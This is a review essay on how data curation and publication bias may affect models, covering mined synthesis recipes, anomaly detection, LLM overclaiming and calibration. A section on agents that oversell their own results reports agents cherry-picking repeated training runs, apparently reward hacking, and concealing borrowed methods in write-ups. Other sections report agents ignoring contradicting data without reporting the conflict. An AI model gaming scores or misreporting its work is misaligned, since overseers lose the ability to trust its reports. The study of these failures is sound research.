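The ozone hole produced thousands of flags in one region, so people could see that something had changed. An odd result in chemistry may be a single entry among thousands. *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights* (Sun and David, 2024) describes what happened to such entries in a project Wenhao Sun had worked on at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The team used software to extract recipes for inorganic materials from published papers, and hoped to train models on them that could predict how to make new materials. It collected 31,782 solid-state recipes, in which chemists grind powders together and heat them, and 35,675 recipes that start from solutions.

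The extraction was a form of cleaning. In the first round, the software identified 53,538 paragraphs about solid-state synthesis, but only 15,144, or 28%, gave a balanced chemical equation. The team dropped the rest rather than include incomplete recipes. Some couldn't have been fixed. In a random check of 100 paragraphs, 30 didn't name all the starting materials and products.

Other recipes may have failed because they were unusual, and a rule meant to keep the recipes accurate probably also made them more conventional. The software balanced equations by adding common gases such as oxygen and carbon dioxide, and Sun and David suspect that it missed reactions that rely on other helper chemicals. The dataset contains no metathesis reactions, in which two compounds exchange components, although one of these is among the more reliable ways to grow crystals of the highly conductive oxide PtCoO₂.

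Models trained on the recipes performed respectably. One predicted heating temperatures to within 100°C half the time. Another matched the published starting materials 82% of the time when allowed up to five suggestions for each material. But the best predictor of temperature was the melting point of the starting materials, which chemists have long used as a rule of thumb for choosing the temperature. Reaction times partly reflect the convenience of leaving an oven on overnight. Sun and David conclude that the models mostly learned how chemists think, which fits Jia and colleagues' finding that popular ingredients worked no better than unpopular ones.

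The superconductor YBCO, an oxide of yttrium, barium and copper, shows what such a model would miss. The dataset has 237 recipes for this family of materials, and 80% of them use barium carbonate as the source of barium. The carbonate breaks down only at very high temperatures, so chemists often have to bake the mixture for many hours, grind it up and bake it again. Barium peroxide breaks down at 550°C, and in an experiment that Sun took part in, it produced superconducting YBCO in 25 minutes. About 5% of the peroxide turns into carbonate in air over time, which makes it hard to weigh out accurately. Even so, chemists seem to use carbonate mainly because earlier papers used it.

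### How odd recipes led to a new hypothesis

Sun then looked for recipes that broke the usual pattern. He reasoned that a chemist who reports 900°C for 12 hours probably succeeded early, while one who reports 835°C for 3.75 hours probably struggled. Most recipes for oxides of three metals start from three simple oxides, but a few start from a compound that already contains two of the metals, which takes extra work.

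One of these was a recipe for Sr₂FeMoO₆, an oxide of strontium, iron and molybdenum. The researchers first heated all the ingredients together, but the product contained an unwanted compound, SrMoO₄. They then made a strontium–iron oxide before adding the molybdenum, which gave a pure product after two hours at 1,200°C. They described what worked but didn't explain it in terms of energy.

Sun and his colleagues used energies from the Materials Project to find an explanation. Reactions probably begin between pairs of powder grains, because two grains can share a surface but three can meet only at a point. The first pair to react uses up part of the energy that drives the whole process.

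| First pair to react | Energy released (kJ per mole of strontium) | Energy left for the final step |
|---|---|---|
| Strontium and molybdenum oxides | 212 (93% of the total) | 16 |
| Strontium and iron oxides | 53 (about a quarter of the total) | About 175 |

If all three oxides are present, the strontium and molybdenum oxides react first because their reaction releases more energy. The resulting SrMoO₄ is so stable that little energy is left to drive the last step. Making the strontium–iron oxide separately avoids this problem. The hypothesis is that chemists should start from a high-energy intermediate so that most of the energy is released in the last step. Once the researchers knew what to look for, they found about 20 more recipes in the dataset that fitted the pattern.

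Laboratory experiments also tested the hypothesis. X-rays and an electron microscope showed YBCO forming through a series of reactions between pairs of compounds. With barium carbonate, the yttrium and copper oxides reacted first and progress was slow, whereas with barium peroxide, the barium and copper compounds reacted first. A robotic laboratory then made 35 known oxides, spanning 27 elements, in two ways: from the standard three oxides, and from a high-energy intermediate plus the remaining oxide. The intermediate frequently gave better results. The hypothesis is less reliable outside oxides and doesn't consistently predict the first reaction in sulfides or in compounds made only of metals. Some of the intermediates that worked, such as LiPO₃ and LiBO₂, never appear in the mined recipes, so a model trained on those recipes would be very unlikely to suggest them.

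### Why a fitted model gives such recipes almost no weight

Suppose 2 of the 237 YBCO recipes used peroxide. A model trained to predict the source of barium would match the frequencies in the recipes, giving carbonate a probability of 80% and peroxide 0.8%. The loss doesn't depend on which source works better.

Predicting reaction times doesn't help much either. The recipes in the dataset average 54 hours, with a standard deviation of 81. Adding one 25-minute recipe lowers the average by about 14 minutes. That recipe is only 0.66 standard deviations below the average, so the usual outlier rules would keep it, and nothing would lead a model to treat it as special. If peroxide recipes were 54 hours faster with the same scatter, it would take about nine of them for the difference to reach two standard errors.

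So a model can overlook an anomaly because it is rare, even when nobody has removed it. The 25-minute recipe is odd only to someone who knows why the reaction usually takes so long, since it isn't numerically extreme. Sun and David also doubted that any machine-learning system of the time could have worked out the pairwise mechanism without help. They didn't test this, and AI systems have changed a great deal since 2024, but a more capable system would still need to find the odd recipes in the data.

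### Planting anomalies in front of AI agents

A stronger claim is that models learn to disregard anomalies even when they encounter them directly. In 2026, several groups tested this with agents, language models that plan an analysis, run code and report the result. An agent can fail because it doesn't notice the anomaly, or because it notices and then reaches a conclusion that ignores it. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), which covers agents that receive corrupted results from their tools, proposes separating these failures by measuring how often an agent mentions a problem, how often it runs a new check, and how often it adopts the false result anyway.

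In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested three Claude models on 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. For each question, they prepared three versions of the data, with the evidence intact, deleted or reversed, and confirmed each edit with a statistic chosen in advance. The models answered 95% of the questions correctly with intact data and 83% with no data at all.

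When the evidence was missing, agents said in only 35% of runs that the data couldn't settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene that identifies a type of blood-vessel cell. The agent wrote that the gene wasn't in the dataset and still chose it, as "the only option left". When the evidence supported a different answer, agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original in 30%. In most of the runs where they kept the original, they never mentioned a conflict. Yet in only 13% of them did they claim that the data fully supported their answer, so some of these agents may have noticed the problem without explaining it. OpenAI's models behaved similarly.

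Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes, so the models couldn't use what they had learned about those genes in training.

| Ten gene questions | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with no data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Credit for the original answer after its evidence was deleted | 79% | 52% |

The agents could clearly analyse the reversed data. Prior knowledge seems to have stopped them from acting on it, although the codes also removed other useful cues. Relying on prior knowledge isn't always a mistake. If an agent is 99% sure of a fact and sees data that favour the opposite by ten to one, it should still be 91% sure. But it should also report the conflict, and most of these agents didn't.

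Other agents report faults that aren't there. In *DISCERN*, Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 203 life-science tasks, some with planted faults and some with sound data. When asked to vet sound data, agents accepted them in only 19 of 64 cases. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepted 12.5% of the sound datasets and Claude Opus 5 accepted 62.5%. Models that had simply learned to ignore anomalies would not raise so many false alarms. But agents didn't always act on the problems they found. In 30% of the 425 cases where an agent fully recognized a problem with an analysis, its conclusions didn't fully reflect that problem.

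The instructions may explain part of the difference. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested four models on 64 short radiology scenarios, each containing a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The models mentioned the second finding almost every time when asked to report everything significant, in 8–53% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and never when told to report only the nodule. This is the clearest evidence of a model leaving out something it can recognize. The scenarios were artificial and the models are now old, but each model read the same text under every instruction, so a lack of ability can't explain the gap. When a second model reviewed 24 cases with an open-ended question, it recovered every omitted finding.

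Some failures do look like a lack of ability. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turned 30 neuroscience papers into simulated research projects and sometimes gave agents a plausible but false result. When shown the false results on their own and asked whether they were valid, many models from 2025 were right about half the time, no better than guessing. During a project, the share of false results that agents responded to by repeating the study could be even lower. Cui interprets this as a decline in judgement during long tasks. However, the two figures measure different things, because an agent may doubt a result and still decide that repeating the study isn't worth the effort.

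Individual cases show systems failing to flag anomalies and failing to act on anomalies they noticed. *Agon* (2026) reports that an automated research system recorded all 1,280 of a robot's attempts as normal, although the robot never touched its target. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), an agent noted that its proposed molecule should produce a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three, but it kept the molecule as its final answer. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes an agent on a physics project that saw that the data contradicted a false claim the researchers had planted, and rejected the claim. The agent then defended its own choice with three claims that its own tables refuted.

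### Is cleaning the cause?

None of these experiments varied the training data, so they can't show that cleaning taught the agents this behavior. Other explanations are at least as plausible. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that a system trained to maximize a single score will tend to discard a result that lowers the score instead of learning from it. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) suggests that training rewards models for producing an answer but not for withholding one. Neither paper tests its explanation in a controlled experiment, but both explanations fit the finding that changing the task often helps. When Zhang and Li let agents answer that the data were insufficient, credit for unsupported answers fell by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on intact data. Shin's reviewer also worked without retraining.

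The best evidence that removing data can have this effect is still the FourCastNet experiment. Models trained without strong tropical cyclones were given a starting map that contained one, and they predicted that it would weaken. This supports the claim for one model and for the complete removal of a type of event. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on language models, which would train the same model on papers with and without their anomalous results and then plant anomalies in the data it is given.

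### Residuals as an anomaly detector

Models can also help people find anomalies. A residual is the difference between an observation and a model's prediction. Dividing it by the model's typical error for that kind of case gives a standardized residual:

*z* = (observed value − predicted value) / typical error.

Suppose a model predicts 300 DU of ozone over Halley in October, with a typical error of 25. A reading of 200 DU would pass a range check with a lower limit of 180, but its standardized residual of −4 makes it well worth investigating. A good model can reveal anomalies that a range check would miss. ECMWF's first-guess check does almost the same calculation when it compares a pressure reading with a forecast. The difference is whether people treat a large residual as a reason to reject the reading or to investigate it.

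Cleaning can help here, because a model trained on many anomalies of the same kind learns to predict them, and its typical error grows. In the ozone example, some of the October training readings might be 200 DU, with the rest scattered around 300.

| Share of 200 DU readings in training | Prediction (DU) | Typical error (DU) | Standardized residual of a new 200 DU reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 25 | −4.0 |
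| 1% | 299 | 27 | −3.7 |
| 30% | 270 | 50 | −1.4 |

Someone who wants to detect anomalies may therefore do best to fit the model to data without them and then apply it to data that include them. But the cleaning can go too far. If the ordinary readings follow a bell curve and a curator removes those more than two standard deviations from the mean, the model will underestimate their standard deviation by 12%. A limit of three estimated standard deviations will then flag 0.83% of ordinary readings instead of 0.27%, and the extra false alarms make real anomalies harder to spot.

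For text, the equivalent of a residual is the loss on an individual record. In the YBCO example, a model that gives carbonate a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.2 on a carbonate recipe and 4.8 on a peroxide recipe. The model would almost never recommend peroxide, but sorting the recipes by loss would put peroxide near the top, along with extraction errors. Sun and David report an accuracy score of 93% for the chemical compositions in the solid-state recipes but only 51% for complete recipes, so a chemist would have to check many errors to find one useful recipe.

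### What the data must still contain

A model's predictions can be checked only where someone has taken measurements. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) describes a test in which two AI agents had to find the equation behind a set of measurements. The equation included a narrow peak, and the starting data had a gap there. A common strategy is to measure next where the best candidate equations disagree. In this test, smooth curves fitted to the existing data agreed across the gap, so this strategy steered new measurements away from the peak. Curators who thin out data in regions that seem well understood could create a similar blind spot. Keeping some measurements in those regions, or taking new ones at random, could reveal errors in a model that would otherwise be missed.

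Datasets also need to keep the rejected values, preferably with the raw measurements behind them. NASA's team could recalculate the Antarctic ozone because it still had the satellite data and only needed better profiles to interpret them. If the dataset had contained only blanks in place of the flagged values, the team could have located the unusual readings but not recovered their values.

The number of flags by place and month is useful information. Suppose a check normally flags 1 in 1,000 readings at random, and one region supplies 10,000 readings a month. That region should get about 10 flags a month, and rarely more than 20. If it gets 7,000, either the instrument has failed or conditions there have changed. The spike would be harder to notice in an annual global total covering 50 million measurements.

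People need independent measurements with labelled sources to tell a failed instrument from a real change. One comparison may not be enough, since the South Pole readings made NASA's correct satellite values look wrong. The Halley readings would have supported the satellite values, but the British group didn't send its readings to the international archive NASA used.

Records extracted from papers also need a link to the original text. Sun understood the Sr₂FeMoO₆ recipe only because the dataset kept an identifier for each paper, so he could go back and read about the failed first attempt. The extraction software had collected the ingredients, temperatures and times, but not that explanation.

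## Does training on published papers make language models overclaim?

A language model trained on papers learns both what scientists found and how they word their claims. In tests, many language models overclaim when they summarize research, stating findings more broadly or more firmly than the evidence supports. Some also overclaim when they report their own research. It is much harder to show that they learned this from published papers, because developers also train them in other ways that can reward confident answers.

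### How often papers report success

Fanelli (2010), in *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, sampled 2,434 papers that tested a hypothesis, from journals in 20 disciplines. In 84% of them, the researchers reported full or partial support for the hypothesis. The share ranged from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* cites a later study by Fanelli of 4,656 papers, in which the positive share rose from 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007. The number of negative results did not fall over that time, but the number of positive results grew faster.

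Scientists prefer to test ideas they expect to be right, so a high share of positive results doesn't prove bias. But the share can only go so high without bias. Many researchers plan a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If every study met that standard, every hypothesis were true and every result were published, 80% of papers would be positive. Counting partial support as positive, as Fanelli did, raises the figure somewhat. Even so, 91.5% is hard to reach unless some negative results go unpublished or become positive during the analysis.

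Registered reports give a better comparison. A journal decides whether to publish a registered report by reviewing the study's plan, before anyone knows the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology with the first in each of 152 ordinary papers. It found support for that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

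If selective publication alone turned 44% into 96%, positive results would have to be about 30 times as likely to be published as negative ones. Other measurements suggest a much smaller ratio. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with 48% of negative ones, a ratio of about two. *Preregistration in practice* describes two comparisons in psychology between ordinary studies and ones whose researchers had filed a plan in advance. In the first, 79% of the ordinary studies and 64% of the preplanned ones had positive results. In the second, the shares were 66% and 48%. Selective publication would need a ratio of only about two to produce either gap.

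These two comparisons may understate the problem, because a researcher who has filed a plan can still leave a disappointing result unpublished. But the gap that Scheel and colleagues found probably has other causes besides selective publication. Some psychologists try several analyses until one supports their hypothesis, and those who choose registered reports may be testing riskier ideas. Scheel and colleagues say only that less publication bias and fewer false positives are a plausible factor.

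### When the reported successes are wrong too

Missing failures account for only part of the skew. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that use machine learning to try to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical software. Of the 82 papers that made the comparison, 76 claimed that machine learning did better, 4 claimed that it did worse, and 2 reported similar or mixed results.

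McGreivy and Hakim then checked whether each of the 76 comparisons was fair. A fair comparison had to be made at equal accuracy or equal running time, because standard software also gets faster if the user accepts a rougher answer. It also had to use a standard method that was efficient for that equation. By these rules, 60 of the 76 papers had used a weak baseline. They reran the comparisons from ten papers with a stronger standard method, which won in seven. The most cited of the ten had claimed a speed-up of up to 1,000 times, which fell to 7 times in the rerun. Another had claimed that its method was 12 times faster than standard software, but the rerun found it was at least 35 times slower.

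McGreivy and Hakim also looked at whether researchers leave out unfavorable comparisons. Physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique, are known to be slower than standard software at solving fluid equations. In a random sample of 60 papers that used them for this, only 5 mentioned relative speed in the abstract, and only 7 mentioned it anywhere. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat standard software, 61 put the comparison in the abstract. The review covers one subfield, and McGreivy and Hakim call their findings evidence of biased reporting, not proof. Still, it is hard to think of another reason researchers would report speed so much more often when their method is faster.

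For a language model, this matters more than the missing papers do. Even if a developer added every unpublished failure to the training data, the data would still contain the claim of a 1,000-fold speed-up.

Selection can also make correct methods look better than they are, particularly in small studies. Suppose a test for a brain disorder is truly 75% accurate, and researchers publish only when they measure more than that. The published accuracy will average about 80% in studies of 50 people, but about 76% in studies of 1,000, because chance moves the result less in larger studies. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) reports this pattern in published work on diagnosing brain disorders with machine learning, where reported accuracy falls as the number of patients grows.

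Researchers modelled how published accuracies arise, including overfitting (tuning a method too closely to the data at hand) and a publication cutoff, to estimate what accuracy the field could actually reach. The estimate for schizophrenia was 73%, with a range of 70–81%, and a later study of 1,100 people reported 80%. The estimate for autism was 87%, but a study of 1,026 people reached only 75%, below that estimate's range. A statistician can therefore sometimes correct the skew in published results, though not reliably. Training a language model to predict the next word includes no such correction.

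The strength of a claim can vary even within one paper. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the abstract and conclusion tended to make stronger claims than the discussion. Thelwall worries that models often have only the abstract because they lack access to the full text. Using a language model for the ratings is a weakness in a study of whether such models judge claims well. But McGreivy and Hakim noticed something similar by reading papers themselves. They found three that used a weak baseline in the abstract and a stronger one in later sections.

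### The argument that models inherit the skew

Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that a model trained mostly on positive results acquires a distorted picture of science "in which most experiments succeed". It may then misjudge which lines of research are promising, and miss flaws when it acts as a peer reviewer. Lee's evidence that training on failures would help includes work by Toniato and colleagues, who used failed chemical reactions to improve a language model's predictions.

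A large language model trained on papers will learn that most of them report success, but it won't necessarily predict success for most experiments. Its training data also include textbooks, news and much writing about publication bias. Lee cites the widely repeated figure that more than 90% of drug candidates that enter clinical trials are never approved. A model asked about a new drug might well rely on that figure instead of on the tone of journal articles, but only an experiment can show which affects its answer more.

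Lee proposes two experiments. In the first, researchers would take 200–500 completed clinical trials from a public registry, give several models only the information available when each trial began, and ask them to estimate its probability of success. Lee expects the models to overestimate this probability for trials that failed. In the second, the models would see records of related trials before answering. These would be only successes, only failures, both, or both with the causes of failure explained. Lee expects that showing only successes would make the predictions worse than showing no records. Lee states that the paper contains no empirical validation.

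The first experiment should use only trials that finished after the model's training did, because the model may remember the outcomes of earlier ones. It should also compare the model's average prediction with the actual success rate. If 30% of the trials succeed and the model's predictions average 50%, the model is too optimistic by 20 percentage points. High predictions for some of the failed trials would not show that the model is too optimistic, since even a perfect forecaster gives good odds to some trials that fail. A clear result would show that the model is too optimistic, but it would not show why.

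### The null result gap

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to put a number on the skew. The concern is with "AI scientists", systems that search the literature, propose hypotheses, test them and write up the results. Chauhan defines the null result gap as

Δ = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true or replicate.

For psychology, the example uses 0.92 for the first share and 0.36 for the second, a gap of 0.56. The 0.92 is an assumption, though it is close to Fanelli's figure. The 0.36 comes from a large project in which other laboratories repeated 100 psychology studies and replicated about 36% of the results.

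The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because the definition covers all published hypotheses, including those that papers reported as failures, while a replication rate is usually measured on successes. If 36% of the positive papers are right, true positives make up 0.92 × 0.36, or 33%, of the literature. The other 8% of papers reported no effect, but some of those effects may be real, so the gap lies between 0.51 and 0.59. This barely changes the conclusion. Larger uncertainties are that a failed replication doesn't prove the original claim false and that 100 studies may not represent a whole field. Chauhan also gives rough gaps of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, and describes all three as order-of-magnitude estimates.

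The next step is weaker. Chauhan argues that an AI scientist enlarges the gap at three stages. A search for a hypothesis mostly finds papers that support it, the language model turns them into a tidy story, and an automated reviewer prefers confident, novel claims. Each stage gets a multiplier, and

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 2.18.

Nobody measured these multipliers in a working system. Chauhan chose them as cautious round numbers, guided by studies of related biases. The 1.4, for example, is loosely based on a finding in social science that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones, and Chauhan acknowledges that this doesn't translate into a factor of 1.4. Lower values of 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1 give a product of 1.52, which Chauhan takes as a sign that the conclusion is robust. But the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the product could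 never show a reduction. A reviewer that looked up failed replications might have a multiplier of 0.5, which would bring the product to 0.91.

The paper also leaves unclear what the 2.18 multiplies. Applied to the psychology gap, it gives 1.22, but a difference between two shares can't exceed 1, so Chauhan calls the result an index. If the pipeline instead multiplies the odds that a hypothesis looks successful, a share of 0.92 (odds of 11.5 to 1) rises to 0.96 (about 25 to 1), and the gap grows from 0.56 to 0.60. The same factor could therefore double the gap or increase it only slightly, depending on what it multiplies.

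Chauhan gives the hypothetical example of an AI scientist studying ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. Early papers supported the idea, but a large replication across many laboratories found little sign of it. An AI scientist that retrieved only the early papers could propose new treatments based on the idea, and every citation would be genuine. Chauhan also cites measurements of a similar weakness. In one study, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised serious concerns, and none of the reports mentioned the retractions or concerns. A retraction notice is usually a separate document, so a model can learn the paper without learning that the journal withdrew it.

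### Summaries that go further than the paper

The most thorough direct test is by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models and compared them with the originals, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a conclusion:

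- It drops the limits on who or what the result applies to. "Among the patients in the trial" becomes a statement about patients in general.
- It changes the past tense to the present, so that a drug that reduced pain in a study now "reduces pain".
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

In one case, an abstract reported that a diabetes drug, at two specific weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease.

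The table gives the share of texts with at least one broad conclusion, for the 100 abstracts from medical journals. Some models were also asked not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 2 | 19% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | |
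| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. For the full articles, they also compared the models' summaries with ones that specialists had written for doctors. The specialists' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the specialists'.

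All these models are now old, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. The measure is also strict, because Peters and Chin-Yee counted any conclusion that went beyond the original, whether or not it was justified, and a change of tense was enough. That standard is reasonable for someone who asked for a summary, but many of the 89% would not mislead anyone badly.

Broadening a claim is different from favouring positive results, because negative results can be broadened too. One of the abstracts reported that caffeinated coffee had not led to significantly more premature heartbeats. ChatGPT's summary overclaimed by turning this into the general statement that coffee does not significantly increase them. If models learned to overclaim because failures are missing from published papers, they should broaden positive findings more than negative ones. The published rates combine the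 two, so they can't show whether this happens.

The models could have learned from published papers to state conclusions broadly. Broad conclusions appeared in 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, but in only 20 of the 100 from medical journals. A model that learned this habit from scientific writing in general and applied it to a medical abstract would make just the kind of error that Peters and Chin-Yee found. They suggest this explanation themselves, comparing it to the way models pick up social biases from text.

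The differences between models are evidence against this explanation, at least as a complete one. Developers don't disclose which papers they use, but large models probably learn from much of the same scientific literature. On the same 100 abstracts, however, the rate ranged from 19% to 89% across models. The settings used to generate the text also mattered. Language models choose each word partly at random, and when the researchers removed nearly all the randomness, the odds of a broad conclusion fell by 76%.

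### Do models believe what they read?

A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), examined how models judge claims rather than how they write them. Members of the public, scientists and language models rated scientific conclusions, including generics, which are general statements without a qualifier such as "some" or "most". The models gave higher ratings than either group of people in every field tested. This might explain the summaries, since a model that rates general claims as more credible may be less likely to qualify them.

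The study offers several explanations without testing them. One is that models may not learn to allow for publication bias, as experts do when they combine many studies and account for missing negative results. To limit misinformation, developers may also train models to trust scientific sources. The high ratings may sometimes be right, since DeepSeek-V3.1 often defended its rating by citing related findings or a consensus in the field. Someone who knows that ten other studies agree with a claim should find it more credible than someone who has read only the sentence stating it.

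However, wording alone can raise the score a model gives a paper. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) reports a small experiment in which a model reviewed a paper five times with exaggerated praise added to key sections and five times without it. The scores were higher with the praise. In another test, the model's answers about a paper relied mainly on the abstract even when it had more of the text, so giving a model the full text may not be enough to remove the problem that Thelwall describes.

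### Agents that oversell their own results

Models now also write up their own experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published in October by the research group Epoch AI, describes a test of whether models can invent a useful training method. Two agents, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each received 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to improve on a strong existing method. For comparison, Epoch used a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

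Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, once Epoch allowed for its slower training, and Fable's technique gave no real improvement. But both agents' write-ups reported inflated results, because the agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a method does nothing and its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than average. Fable's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the agents' mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the agents had drawn on.

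This looks like publication bias on a small scale. The reader hears about only the best of ten runs, much as the reader of a journal hears about the study that worked. But the agents' working notes suggest that they did not learn the habit from papers. Both models recognized that the repeats would falsely raise their scores, and Fable wrote that it was running them "purely to fish for better checkpoints". An agent that naively believed experiments usually succeed would not write that. Owen and Bye think the behaviour is probably reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, though they add that confusion or incoherence could also be involved.

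More knowledge of the field did not make the reports more candid. The training data of two newer models probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra, the better of the two, based its solution on a partial copy of that method and never mentioned it. The test covers one task and a few models, so it can't show how common such reports are.

### Training that rewards confidence

The main rival explanation is the further training that developers give a model, on tasks and on human judgements, after it has learned to predict text. They often use reinforcement learning with a rating model, as in Toniato and colleagues' chemistry experiment, except that the ratings reflect which of two answers people preferred. If people prefer a clear, confident answer to a hedged one, the model will hedge less. Peters and Chin-Yee cite studies in which this kind of training made models more helpful but also led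 them to express unwarranted confidence or to hedge less.

Automatic grading can have the same effect. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average by answering. Giving it a point for correctly declining changes the incentive.

How the two causes combine is easy to show for a simple case. Suppose a model can end a summary with either a broad conclusion or a restricted one. Developers usually penalize the model for moving too far from what it learned from text. With the standard form of that penalty, the best the model can do is

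final odds of a broad conclusion = odds learned from text × *e*^(*d*/*β*),

where *d* is the extra reward for the broad version and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Say that a model would write a broad conclusion 20% of the time after learning from text alone, which is odds of 0.25. If *d* is twice *β*, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4 to 1.85, and the model now writes broad conclusions 65% of the time. That is the difference between the medical abstracts and ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. The match is only an illustration, since nobody outside the company knows what the model would have done before the later training. But it shows that a modest preference among raters could account for the whole effect. It also shows that the causes multiply. If the text had taught the model odds of 0.5 instead of 0.25, the same reward would take it to 79%.

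Peters and Chin-Yee see a hint of the reward effect in ChatGPT-4.5, which broadened conclusions less than most of the other new models. It was available only as a preview when they tested it, and they reason that a model still in development has had less of the training that produces the effect. This is weak evidence, because the preview model differed from the others in many ways. The three Claude models are better evidence that later training matters, because their summaries stayed relatively close to the original texts even though the models were presumably trained on similar papers. But their developer may also have chosen different training text.

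The causes are also hard to separate in principle. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* blames both, and notes that the people who rate answers share the views found in the published literature. So a rater may reward an overclaim because papers have made it sound normal. The same paper reports that 12 leading models from four providers tended to produce similar scientific hypotheses, which it considers consistent with later training pushing models towards a consensus. But learning from the same papers might also lead models to similar hypotheses.

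### How to tell the causes apart

The two explanations make different predictions about the same model at different stages, and about what would happen if its training text changed.

| Main cause | Before later training | After later training | Adding negative results to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Already overclaims | Little change | Reduces overclaiming |
| Later training | Follows the source closely | Overclaims | Little effect |
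| Both | Overclaims somewhat | Overclaims more | Reduces it in part |

Comparing the stages is the easier test, because some developers release both versions of a model. A model that has only learned to predict text is poor at following a request for a summary, so researchers could instead give it an abstract and measure the probability it assigns to each of two prepared continuations. These could be "the drug reduced pain in this trial" and "the drug reduces pain". The same pair would work at both stages. If half of the abstracts reported negative results, researchers could also test whether models are more likely to broaden positive findings than negative ones.

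The decisive test is to change the training text. Researchers would train one copy of a model from the start on ordinary papers and another on a collection with many added papers that report negative results, then give both the same later training. A third copy, trained with more ordinary papers in place of the added ones, would control for the amount of text, much as Sun and colleagues controlled for the amount of data with FourCastNet. The added papers should also match the others in field and style. Registered reports, for example, contain more negative results but probably also more cautious wording, so a model might learn to write cautiously without learning how often experiments fail.

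The tests of summaries, ratings and agents described above show that many of the models tested have learned to consistently favour claims broader or more positive than the evidence supports. They don't show how much of this comes from training on papers, because none of them varied the training text.

Lee suggests a test that needs no new models. The share of positive results in journals exceeds the true success rate in trial registries by much more in some branches of medicine than in others. If models overestimate success most where that difference is largest, publication bias is a likely cause, because the same later training applies to every branch. The comparison would still have to allow for how hard each branch is to predict. If a model has little information about a disease and defaults to a guess of 50%, it will overestimate success most where trials fail most often, regardless of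 what journals in that branch have published.

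## Do cleaned datasets lead models to misstate uncertainty?

Many scientific models give a numerical uncertainty with their predictions, such as an error bar on an energy or a 90% chance that an answer is right. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 90% chance are right 90% of the time. Cleaning can harm calibration because the model learns how much results vary using only the data that curators kept.

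### Noise and lack of data

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the measurements. If two laboratories measure the solubility of the same compound and disagree, no single prediction can match both results. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, as when a weather model's training set contains no strong tropical cyclones. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it doesn't make a new measurement less noisy.

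| Cleaning step | Uncertainty it hides |
|---|---|
| Averaging repeated measurements | Noise in a single measurement |
| Keeping only repeats that agree | Noise |
| Dropping ranges and error bars | Noise, and which values are rough |
| Deleting outliers | Noise, plus lack of data if the outliers are real extremes |
| Leaving out a whole kind of case | Lack of data |

Some models learn their error bars directly. For each case, the model predicts a value *ŷ* and a variance σ², and the loss is

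(*y* − *ŷ*)² / 2σ² + ½ ln σ².

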